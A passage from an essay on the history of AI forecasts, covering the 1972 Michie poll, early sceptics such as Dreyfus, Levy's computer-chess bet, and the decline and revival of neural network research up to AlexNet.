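The founders also had an argument that artificial intelligence was possible, which anyone could check, so they weren't right about that merely by luck. McCarthy and colleagues wrote that if a machine can do a job, then someone can program a computer to simulate that machine. Anyone who accepts that the brain is a physical machine, and that a big enough computer could simulate it, has to accept that artificial intelligence is possible. But the argument doesn't imply a date, and it would have been just as good in 1956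 if the work had been going to take two hundred years.

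## Did other people judge AI's prospects better than its founders did?

The founders may have predicted dates that were too early because the evidence of the 1950s and 1960s misled everyone, or because they were unusually hopeful. Colleagues less inclined to make predictions, scientists in neighbouring fields and a few outright critics saw the same programs at the same time. If most of these people expected slower progress, the evidence alone can't explain the founders' early dates.

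### The poll of 1972

The earliest known survey about human-level AI dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who led the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, published the results as a graph in his *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He reported that 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field took part. They estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post that a colleague wrote on behalf of Kaj Sotala, gives the counts for the 63 who answered this question.

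| Answer | People | Share | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% | 1977 | No forecasts to score |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% | 1982 | Too early |
| 20 years | 16 | 25% | 1992 | Too early |
| 50 years | 20 | 32% | 2022 | Too early on a strict reading, close on a loose one |
| More than 50 years | 26 | 41% | After 2022 | Still open on a strict reading |

The median of the 63 forecasts was 50 years, or 2022. But respondents could not choose anything between 20 and 50 years. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have rounded it up to 50. If the twenty people who chose 50 years actually expected waits spread evenly between 20 and 50, the true median was about 42 years, or 2014.

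Either date looks reasonable from 2026. Some people would say that current systems already show adult human intelligence, in which case the 50-year answer was nearly exact. By a stricter standard, no system has reached that level yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that central estimates from prediction markets fall in the 2030s, and that a large survey of experts had a median of 2047. If 2047 is right, the 50-year answer will have been too short by a factor of 1.5, compared with factors of two to seven for the founders' forecasts.

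The respondents were not hostile to AI. Most thought that achieving the field's goals would enrich human culture. About half thought there was a negligible risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, and most of the others called the risk substantial.

Michie's article also shows that researchers had learned something since Dartmouth about which tasks were hard. He wrote that everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way around and at putting objects together by hand and eye. In his comparison, the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon had an easier job than a machine that had to walk to the tobacconist and back. A few equations described everything in the Apollo computer's world, but the walking machine might find the stairs blocked or the door locked.

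Sotala compared the 1972 answers with a database of predictions that experts had published of their own accord. He sorted the published predictions into the poll's categories and found that the poll respondents' forecasts were clearly later. He called this a single data point, but thought it gave some support to the idea that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than "the self-selected predictions that we keep hearing about". The sorting may exaggerate the gap. Sotala counted a published forecast of 30 years as 20, but a 1972 respondent who expected 30 years might well have chosen 50 because 20 was too soon.

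Grace went further. She argued that if the 63 respondents disagreed with the only eleven other predictions in the database from before 1980, the eleven were the outliers. She also noted that their median wait of 50 years was longer than in almost every later survey up to 2015, where the median was usually 30 to 40. Only a quarter of the researchers in 1972 said "twenty years", the forecast that people joke AI researchers have always made.

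The poll has two weaknesses as evidence about the founders' contemporaries. Nobody knows how the 67 were chosen, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll. It also came fifteen years after Simon's banquet address, when his deadline for the chess championship had passed and the American government had given up on machine translation. Muehlhauser found that histories of the field agree that most AI researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be by the early to mid 1970s, if not sooner. Some of the 63 may therefore have agreed with Simon in 1957 and changed their minds. The change of mood had reached print by 1973, when Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, described machines as "still remote" from human thought. Two of the four worked at the Stanford Research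 Institute, whose robot *Life* had presented in 1970 as able to think.

It is fairer to compare the poll with the founders' latest forecasts. In 1972, the date Good had estimated in 1970 was 22 years away, and Minsky's "within a generation" meant another 20 to 25 years. Both men would have had to choose the 20-year answer, which puts them among the most optimistic 27% of respondents.

### Careful people before the disappointments

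Claude Shannon, one of the four men who signed the Dartmouth proposal, was cautious long before 1972. At a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, Shannon described a chart that a mathematician friend, Ed Moore, had drawn of the scientists who worked with computers. It ranged from those who thought of computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought computers were already doing something close to thinking. Moore had placed Shannon slightly on the believers' side of the middle. The chart suggests that people at the time knew how much their colleagues disagreed.

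Shannon accepted that a computer can imitate any machine, including the brain if the brain is one. But he added that the imitation is usually much slower than the original, and that somebody must first describe the original exactly, which nobody could do for the brain. He also pointed out that the brain's local wiring looks rather random and that the brain keeps working after losing many parts, whereas one wrong connection usually makes a computer fail. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job and groups of components worked together. Neural networks now do both tasks in much this way, though they run as programs on digital chips.

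In 1963 Shannon compared AI research to drilling for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs in the next ten or twenty years. He expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets in that time without a breakthrough in brain research, because the largest had a few thousand cells and he estimated that the brain had ten billion. He thought it would be a long time before machines outsmarted people, if they ever did. He gave no date, so we can't score him as we can Simon, but his expectations for the following two decades were about right. He also warned that predictions about technology are more often too timid than too bold, because people extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially.

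The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider dealt with the uncertainty differently, by proposing a plan that didn't depend on an accurate forecast. In a 1960 paper on cooperation between people and computers, he cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers, and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". A forecast that allows any date from 1975 to 2465 can hardly be wrong, but it gives almost no information about AI. Licklider didn't need a narrower one, because the partnership was worth building whichever date was right.

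John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Laboratories, spoke at the 1961 panel about the limits of computers, though he said he was not an expert on them. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false because it was static, based on the computers of the day and on practices already going out of date. Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He said that he wasn't converted, and that people enjoy talking about future events because nobody can prove they won't happen. McCarthy was right that computers would outgrow Pierce's picture, but he had no answer to Pierce's question about how long that would take.

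Shannon, Licklider and Pierce are only three examples, and only Shannon belonged to the core of the field. Muehlhauser looked for more AI scientists who wrote pessimistic forecasts before 1968 and found none, though he did not search exhaustively.

### Dreyfus and the alchemists

The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. His brother worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and according to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through him to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led there. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), the resulting report, compared Newell and Simon to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

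Dreyfus began by reviewing the field's record, and found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in every branch. The chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon announced in 1958 lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but three years later they were not. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. Bar-Hillel, whose report on translation Dreyfus quoted, explained that the start had been so encouraging because researchers had solved many problems quickly, but these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

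Dreyfus then argued that the difficulties had a common source. A program of the time needed every fact and rule spelled out as a separate, unambiguous item, and he thought people avoid this in three ways:

- They keep most of what they know at the edge of their attention. A person betting on a horse looks at its age, jockey and past results, but would also notice if the horse turned out to be allergic to goldenrod. A machine that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that ignored them all would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race.
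- They see what is essential to a problem. A program needs a rule for telling the essential from the inessential, then another rule for choosing that rule, and so on until a programmer steps in and makes the choice.
- They tolerate ambiguity. The meaning of a word depends on the sentence and the meaning of the sentence on its words, so a program that must settle each word before it can settle any other goes round in a circle.

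From this Dreyfus predicted which tasks computers could do. He thought they could handle rote association and simple formal systems such as logic or checkers. They could make only limited progress on chess and difficult mathematics, which involve too many possibilities to work through without judgment that programs lack. They could not manage everyday activities such as understanding language, solving loosely defined problems and recognising varied or distorted patterns. The founders had assumed that all these tasks lay on one scale, so success with the easier ones would lead to success with the harder ones. Dreyfus thought the scale had gaps and that "the boundary is near".

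According to Brey, Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's report vigorously. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Papert wrote that Dreyfus had relied on old papers about the field and mistaken its maturing for stagnation. He compared AI to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on specialised problems and couldn't have built an aeroplane alone. Papert also enjoyed reporting that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press.

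Papert had two better objections. The first was that Dreyfus tended to conclude that a problem was insoluble because one method had failed. The second was that he ignored the size of computers. Even if existing machines had failed for lack of capacity, Papert asked, what might one with a thousand or a million times as much do? This was a very good question about chess, since Deep Blue eventually won largely through speed, but it was incomplete for language, where the extra capacity helped only when researchers used it to train networks.

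Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be weak, partly because Dreyfus had written his dissertation on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. After reading it, he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and found that the AI researchers who replied had often misrepresented it. He did not claim he would certainly have been persuaded in 1965.

That verdict holds for the methods Dreyfus was attacking but not for the limits he set on digital computers. Muehlhauser takes his statements about what a "digital computer" can't do to refer to computers programmed in the style of the day. This reading fits passages where Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, and that only experiment could settle how far faster machines and better programs would get. But he also wrote that machines able to do the everyday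 tasks on his list "could not be digital computers", and that progress on them must await computers of an entirely different sort. Digital computers now write fluent prose and recognise distorted images. Dreyfus was right that nobody would achieve this by spelling everything out for the machine, but he thought a digital computer could work no other way.

### A bet at a party in Edinburgh

In August 1968 the chess player David Levy bet against McCarthy's forecast about computer chess. Accounts differ on the stakes and the opponent, so this one follows Levy's own, from a 2005 interview published as the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Levy, then the Scottish champion, was attending a workshop that Michie ran in Edinburgh. At a party one evening he beat McCarthy at chess, and McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, whose salary was £895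 a year, offered to bet £500 that it wouldn't, and Michie took half the bet.

Papert joined the bet at a later workshop, where he said he would rather bet on five years but accepted £250 on the original ten. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had co-written a chess program, bet another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his own share to £500, with a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped develop. This brought the total to £1,250. Some of the confusion about the stakes may come from *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), which converts the original £500 to $1,250, the same number as the final total in pounds.

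The program's version number is similarly confusing. Levy saw no point in a formal match until Chess 4.5 began to do well, according to a quotation in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, but the program he played in Toronto in 1978 was its successor, Chess 4.7. It ran on a mainframe and could look only a limited distance ahead, so Levy made quiet moves whose purpose would appear long after that. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried sharp tactical play to see what would happen, and the program beat him. He went back to quiet moves, won the fifth game and took the match by 3½ to 1½.

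McCarthy sent a cheque and a friendly letter. He said he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him, and was sorry that the progress had come from programs that examined huge numbers of positions in a fairly dumb way. He had been wrong about the method as well as the date. Levy won a second bet, of $1,000 over five years, and then stopped betting because he could see the programs improving. In 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0, as he had predicted it would. It had taken 21 years instead of ten, about twice as long as McCarthy had predicted.

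Levy was better placed than McCarthy to judge this question. He knew what master chess required, and a few weeks before the party he had easily beaten one of the programs. He kept his forecasts short and revised them as the programs improved. The believers had as much money at risk as he did, so it is hard to dismiss their optimism as salesmanship. Michie, one of the believers, published a poll in which most of his colleagues expected a long wait, and about a year later he doubled his stake on chess programs succeeding soon. The poll concerned a different goal, so the two did not conflict, but he plainly had more faith in chess programs than their record justified.

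### Doubters who went too far

Sceptics also made bad forecasts. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued in a book that computers couldn't translate properly because translation needs intuition, but computers now can. Levy is said to have remarked in 1973 that the idea of a machine world champion belonged in science fiction. If he did, Deep Blue proved him wrong 24 years later. Dreyfus was still sceptical when Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited him to take part in a survey of expert opinion about AI that began in late 2012, the year of deep learning's breakthrough. He refused, saying that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of "the failure of all work in AI". His opinion was published as a quotation but not counted in the averages, which shows how a survey can underrepresent sceptics.

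The field had become very doubtful by 2006, when Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary. All the surviving participants of 1956 attended, along with many prominent AI researchers, some graduate students and a few theoreticians. They voted on the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", wording that echoed the 1955 proposal. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results, which came from the organisers. Of 123 votes, 6 were for within 10 years, 3 for 11 to 25 years, 14 for 26 to 50 years, 50 for more than 50 years and 50 for never.

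In 2006, 81% of the voters thought that the earliest possible date was after 2056, or that it would never happen. In 1972 only 41% had chosen more than 50 years. Nobody can yet say that the 81% were wrong, because no machine simulates every aspect of human intelligence, and "every" is a demanding standard. But the forecasts that Sarma and colleagues collected now centre on dates between the 2030s and 2047. If those forecasts are roughly right, and their goal is close enough to the one voted on in 2006 to compare, the 81% were too pessimistic.

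The wording of the first question probably made participants look more pessimistic than they were. On the same day, they also voted on when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 votes on this second question, 44 (49%) were for 50 years or sooner, including five for "today", compared with 19% on the first. The share of "never" votes was 21%, compared with 41% on the first. Fewer people voted on the second question, which might explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

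Still, these voters had chosen careers in or near AI, so self-selection alone should have produced hopeful answers. One likely explanation is that the field's purpose had changed. Müller and Bostrom write that general AI had become only a long-term guiding idea for most researchers, who worked on specific scientific and engineering problems. Someone who entered AI in the 1990s to improve speech recognition didn't need to believe in thinking machines. Self-selection favors people who believe in a field's current goals, and by 2006 few people in AI were pursuing the goals the founders had announced.

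### The field or its spokesmen

By 1972, the overoptimism came mainly from the field's spokesmen. Most of the computer scientists in Michie's poll expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more. The famous forecasts by Simon and Minsky were at the optimistic end of their colleagues' views, so they don't represent the whole field at that time.

Nobody took a poll between 1956 and 1967, when the boldest forecasts appeared, and it is much harder to clear the community of overoptimism in those years. McCarthy, Michie and Papert were all willing to bet on computer chess, so early dates were common among the leaders of the main laboratories and not limited to two or three outspoken men. Most of the known doubters were at some distance from those laboratories. Pierce worked in communications, Dreyfus worked in philosophy, and Shannon, who was closest, had been a little detached from the start.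 Self-selection would produce this pattern, with the earliest dates coming from the people most committed to the goal, but so could the uneven written record.

The doubters judged better than the founders only on timing and on the weaknesses of existing methods. On whether machines could ever do the work, the founders did better than Taube or Dreyfus. Someone without a stake in the field could have been right about all three, as Shannon nearly was, but it would have taken some effort. Muehlhauser guessed that after fewer than 15 hours of study, spent mostly talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, he might well have come to share their optimism, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He made that guess with hindsight, but Pierce, who had none, kept his doubts after hearing McCarthy and Minsky argue their case in person.

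## Why did some researchers keep working on neural networks when most had left?

Neural networks were an active research subject in 1963, when Claude Shannon said he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two. Minsky and Papert later estimated that as many as a hundred groups experimented with the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with US Navy funding. Within a few years the leading groups had begun to leave the field. Neural networks became popular again in the late 1980s, lost most of their following in the 1990s, and became the dominant approach to AI after 2012. The people now famous for their faith in the method kept working on it while it was unpopular, or joined when hardly anyone else would.

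### The perceptron

Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), draws on interviews with many of the people involved and describes Rosenblatt's first large machine. The machine had a 20 × 20 grid of light sensors, 512 "association units" that each received signals from up to 40 sensors, and eight output units. Only the connections from the association units to the output units could change. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, called its weight, and switched on if the total passed a threshold. After a wrong answer, a training rule adjusted the weights. Rosenblatt claimed that if some setting of the weights gave all the right answers, the rule would find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Minsky didn't believe this at first, but it turned out to be a theorem.

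Rosenblatt (1958) announced in his laboratory's magazine that the world was "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings without human training or control. He thought perceptrons could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands. At the next stage they might translate speech, and eventually they might land aircraft or describe new environments in space. His evidence was much more limited. He calculated that a perceptron with two sets of 100 association units, after training on 100 squares and 100 circles, would classify a new square or circle correctly 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

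Networks now read handwriting, respond to spoken commands and translate speech, but Rosenblatt gave no dates for any of this. He wrote that nobody should expect practical applications soon and that the next stage might take "two years or ten years". He seems to have been less careful with reporters. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he told The New York Times that year that his machine would be the first device to think like a human brain.

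Rosenblatt also knew what was wrong with the perceptron. It classed two shapes as similar if they covered mostly the same sensors, so it did not treat a square on the left of the grid as similar to a square on the right. In a 1962 book he listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the connections in the earlier layers. He thought one of the most baffling was how to separate a figure from its background.

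### What one layer cannot do

The simplest task that defeats a single trainable layer is exclusive-or, which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose both inputs connect directly to an output unit, with weights *a* and *b*, and the unit switches on when its total exceeds a threshold *t*. Exclusive-or then requires four things:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* can't be negative.
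- With only the first input on, the unit must switch on, so *a* > *t*.
- With only the second input on, the unit must switch on, so *b* > *t*.
- With both inputs on, the unit must stay off, so *a* + *b* can't be greater than *t*.

But if *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, since *t* isn't negative. So a unit that switches on for either input alone must also switch on for both together, however long anyone trains it.

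One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output unit. The output unit also has a weight of 1 from each input, and its threshold is 0.5. One input alone gives it a total of 1, which switches it on, while both together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which doesn't. Anyone could set these weights by hand, but nobody had a reliable rule by which a network could learn them. J. K. Hawkins explained both the example and the lack of such a rule in a 1961 review, so specialists already knew about both when Minsky and Papert published their book *Perceptrons* in 1969.

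Minsky and Papert proved something more general in the book. An association unit that sees both inputs can do the hidden unit's job, so they asked how much of a picture the association units would have to see. Extending exclusive-or to a whole picture means telling whether the number of dark points is odd or even, and they showed that this requires at least one unit that sees every point. Rosenblatt's units each saw at most 40 of 400 points, so they could not have done it.

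Perceptrons whose units each take input from only a small patch of the image also can't tell whether a figure is all in one piece, for much the same reason that one layer can't compute exclusive-or. Some figures are in two pieces, become one piece if either the left end or the right end is redrawn, but are in two pieces again if both are. To classify the figures with one redrawn end correctly, the perceptron must add to its score for "connected" for each change. When both ends are redrawn, it adds both amounts and wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

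None of these proofs ruled out networks with several trainable layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about those networks, and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless concluded that the proofs had ruled out neural networks in general. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the work, partly because he thought money was going to misguided applications. But he said that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons could do. He blamed the misreading on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism that explains all of intelligence, which led them to treat any limit on a mechanism as a reason to reject it.

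In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argued that the official history, in which AI had to abandon neural networks, grew out of the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own system of funding and authority. He pointed out that researchers rewrote this history once neural networks revived. This political explanation shows how an intuition came to be treated as a proof, but it explains less well why people stopped working on networks, because they had a real technical problem that none of them could solve.

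### Who left in the 1960s

Two of the three main American groups stopped working on neural networks years before the book appeared. At the Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen's group had built a neural network machine called Minos. Nils Nilsson recalled that when he applied to join in 1961, a researcher there warned him that such work was "premature" and could damage his reputation (quoted in Liu 2024, *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*). By about 1965 the money was running out and nobody in the group had found a way to train more than one layer. The group hired Bert Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught the others Lisp. They went on to build Shakey, the robot that *Life* made famous. Nilsson told Olazaran that he still thought neural networks would have some use, but that he and his colleagues had gone about as far as they could.

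Bernard Widrow at Stanford University had a similar experience. In 1959 he and Marcian Hoff had found another rule for training a single layer, and Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried" to extend it to several layers. The same rule worked very well in antennas that learned to ignore jamming, and later in modems and in devices that remove echoes from telephone lines. Hoff left for Intel. Widrow moved to the applications that worked, though he liked to describe the adaptive part of a modem as a neural network with one neuron. Yann LeCun, a leader of deep learning, told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that the perceptron community never really stopped. He said one branch carried on under the name adaptive filters and another as statistical pattern recognition.

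Nilsson and Widrow left neural network research because they were stuck and had something better to do, not because they had decided that neural networks could never work. Who stayed in the field therefore depended on people's alternatives as well as their beliefs, and these two were probably less pessimistic than their departure suggests.

Rosenblatt kept working on neural networks, although the Navy's research office paid only for small projects and never for the large machines he wanted. He had no security clearance because of his involvement in a peace movement. He spent much of the 1960s on a room-sized speech-recognition machine with 12,000 weights. By the time he finished it, ordinary computers could simulate such networks faster, according to Liu. He died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

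Minsky claimed that the book had put a stop to a literature of several thousand papers. Michael Arbib, who worked on neural networks at the time, thought that money and fashion had already moved to symbolic AI. The dates fit Arbib's account better, but Minsky had been making his case in public since the late 1950s and had been a consultant to the Minos group, so his arguments may have had some effect before the book came out. He had also left the field. In the early 1950s he had built a network of 40 artificial neurons and written his doctoral thesis on the subject, so a later poll of neural network researchers would have missed the field's best-informed critic.

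### Joining a field that had supposedly died

The three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning had not worked on networks before the first decline. Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, when, as he told Communications of the ACM for *Neural Net Worth*, people thought he was "just completely crazy" to work on neural nets. LeCun came across the perceptron as a student in about 1980, in the transcript of a debate about language in which Papert, a prominent critic of perceptrons, praised its ability to learn. He searched the libraries and found hardly any recent work except in Japan, where some researchers had never stopped. Nobody in France could supervise him, so he found a professor in another subject who was willing to sign the papers. Yoshua Bengio entered graduate school later in the 1980s. A student probably has to believe in a field more to join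 it under these conditions than a tenured professor does to stay in it.

The missing training rule turned out to be backpropagation, which was hard to find partly because most researchers used units that were either on or off. With such units, most small changes to a weight make no difference to the output, which is the problem Minsky saw in hill-climbing. If the units respond smoothly, calculus gives the effect of every weight on the final error, starting at the output and going back layer by layer. Paul Werbos worked this out at Harvard in the early 1970s. By Liu's account, Minsky refused to get involved because biologists held that a neuron is on or off, and Werbos's thesis committee thought the idea too simple for a Harvard doctorate. Werbos got his degree but didn't publish the method more widely until 1982.

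Believers could also be slow to accept backpropagation. Hinton at first argued that it would get stuck in local minima, settings where every small change makes the network worse although a much better setting exists elsewhere. He preferred another kind of network, the Boltzmann machine. When he tested backpropagation, he decided it was not much good because the weights looked wrong to him, but he then checked the error and found that it was zero.

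Hinton and two colleagues, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, published a paper in 1986 that made backpropagation popular. In a well-known demonstration from the same period, a network with a hidden layer learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training steps, or about 558 for each of the four cases. Papert asked whether one should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. The question was reasonable, since a programmer could have written the rule in a minute. But the judgement that adding trainable layers would be sterile now looked much weaker.

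### The second decline

LeCun joined Bell Laboratories in 1988 and received a set of about 7,000 handwritten digits from postal codes. Within two months he had beaten all earlier results on them. His convolutional network looked for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which largely removed Rosenblatt's difficulty with the square that moves. By the mid-1990s banks were using his networks to read cheques. At one point the networks read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

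The networks did badly on larger and more complicated images, and a rival method, the support vector machine, was gaining ground. Much of it was developed in LeCun's own group. A support vector machine finds the boundary between two classes of examples that leaves the widest gap between them. It has one layer of adjustable weights, applied to features that a formula fixes in advance. There is a single best boundary, so two people with the same data and settings get the same result, whereas a neural network's result also depends on its starting weights and on the skill of whoever trains it.

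LeCun complained to Mitchell that people mocked neural networks, and that researchers dropped the method because they couldn't analyse it, even though it worked better. His complaint is partly fair, since his cheque readers were in daily use at the time, but it comes from someone whose approach later won. Hinton has conceded that support vector machines worked well and needed less expertise, and a researcher who wanted good results on a small dataset in 1998 had sensible reasons to choose one.

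LeCun himself left for a while. His employer, AT&T, split up in 1996. The researchers went to one company, the engineers who had developed the cheque readers to another, and the patents on convolutional networks to a third, which didn't know what they were. LeCun became head of a department and decided that his group would not work on neural networks. For about five years, until 2001, he mostly worked on compressing scanned documents for the internet. He returned to neural networks in 2002, after leaving AT&T. A poll of neural network researchers in 1999 might well have left him out, although he was one of the method's firmest believers.

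### The reasons they gave

The believers' oldest argument was that brains are networks of connected cells that can learn, see and talk, so some network that learns can do these things. Bengio said he was attracted by the prospect of finding something general that would explain human intelligence and also allow people to build intelligent machines. The brain argument is as good a reason to think the goal was possible as the founders' argument that a computer can simulate any machine, and it has the same gap. It doesn't show that the very simplified units in a computer program are close enough to brain cells, that backpropagation resembles whatever the brain does, or when the goal would be reached.

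LeCun had a more specific reason. He thought the interesting problem was how a program could learn features, the properties of an image or sound that it uses to classify it. Experts usually designed the features (edges at certain angles, say), and the program learned only how much weight to give each one. Unlike support vector machines, networks with several layers can learn the features themselves, so LeCun found the rival methods clever but beside the point. His opponents could reply that experts' features worked better on most images, which was true for a long time.

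The cheque readers were the best evidence of the three because they didn't depend on anyone's intuition. A network had learned its own features from examples and was doing a job that banks paid for. But digits are small, simple shapes on a plain background, and experience with early AI programs had already shown that success on simple problems can reveal little about harder ones.

Hinton also had a general argument for persistence. He told Communications of the ACM that if your intuitions are good you should follow them, and if they are bad it doesn't matter what you do. But it does matter, because people with bad intuitions could work on somebody else's idea. Somebody who accepts Hinton's reasoning also can't learn from colleagues who disagree, and such people will tend to be the ones who stay when most others leave.

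### From a small programme to ImageNet

In 2004 Hinton started a research programme on neural computation with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. It brought the scattered believers together, and LeCun says they set out to revive other researchers' interest in neural networks. In 2007 the organisers of NIPS, the main conference on the subject, rejected the group's proposal for a workshop. The group used the Canadian money to hold an unofficial one, and hundreds of people came. By then they were calling their subject "deep learning", partly because "neural network" had become an embarrassment and they wanted a name that would get their papers read.

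Late in 2011, Yann LeCun and his colleagues submitted a paper to a leading computer vision conference. It described a convolutional network that labelled every pixel in a photograph. LeCun says that the network matched or beat the best existing results and ran fifty times faster than its nearest rival, but that all three reviewers were very negative. One asked why anyone would learn features that they could design by hand. Another conference accepted the paper.

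The results of a 2012 contest changed people's minds about neural networks. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Stanford, had built ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, and ran a yearly competition on a smaller set of about 1.4 million in 1,000 categories. Programs could make five guesses for each picture. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, with little improvement between the two years. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up, according to IEEE Spectrum. Almost everyone in the next year's contest used neural networks.

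According to Understanding AI, the winning design, AlexNet, differed little in structure from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable weights, while a network he described in 1998 had 60,000. Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics chips made for video games. The two people who supplied the other essential parts, the chips and the photographs, had not been thinking about neural networks. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opened his company's chips to general computing in the hope of selling them to scientists, and Li, who supplied the photographs, considered neural networks outdated. Because the believers persisted, somebody was ready to use the chips and the photographs when they arrived, but persistence alone would not have produced either.

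### Could anyone have known in 1995?

Hinton later said that work on neural networks had gone wrong in the 1990s because computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and researchers had started their networks with badly chosen weights. His figure for data fits what happened in image recognition. Li's earlier collection of 9,000 photographs had become a standard test, and the set used in the ImageNet contest was about 150 times larger.

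The starting weights matter because each layer multiplies the error signal on its way back by a factor that depends on the weights. If the weights are small and the factor is a quarter, the signal shrinks after eight layers to (1/4)⁸, about one part in 65,000, and the earliest layers learn almost nothing. With a factor of 0.9, 43% of the signal would survive. A researcher in 1995 could have discovered this much without a faster computer, by measuring the signal in each layer and trying larger weights. Some remedies were also quite simple. LeCun says that a different type of unit, proper scaling of the signals and a few other tricks eventually made deep networks trainable without the separate preparation of each layer that he and Hinton had thought essential.

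The shortage of computing power was much harder to establish. In 1995 networks read digits well and handled photographs badly, which could have meant either that the networks were too small or that the method only suited simple shapes. Training a network on 700 digits and then on 7,000 might have shown that more data helped, but not whether the improvement would continue through another factor of a hundred on a harder task. Nobody could run the decisive experiment, because neither the chips nor the photographs existed. That year two of LeCun's colleagues at Bell Laboratories bet on whether anyone would explain large neural networks and whether anyone would still use them, without mentioning faster computers.

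If someone had known that computers needed to be about a thousand times faster, they could easily have worked out when that would happen. Computing speed for a given price was doubling roughly every eighteen months to two years, so a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, would take 15 to 20 years and arrive between 2010 and 2015. But nobody could have worked out the thousandfold figure from the evidence available in 1995, so researchers who said "we need faster computers" were guessing, although they turned out to be right.

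Researchers had also guessed that bigger machines would work better when that guess was wrong. Minsky recalled, according to Olazaran, that by 1965 the perceptron groups were asking for money to build bigger machines. A perceptron a thousand times larger would still have had only one trainable layer, and would still have needed a unit connected to the whole picture to tell whether the number of black points was odd or even.

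## Which expectations of the neural network researchers came true?

The neural network researchers were right about the direction of their field. They had argued for decades that programs which learn their own features would beat other methods at vision, speech and language. LeCun recalls in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that practically every speech recogniser on a phone used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers on deep learning for speech. Hinton told VentureBeat in 2022 that nearly all computer vision research had switched to neural networks by 2013, although in 2007 people had still thought two papers on deep learning were too many for one conference.

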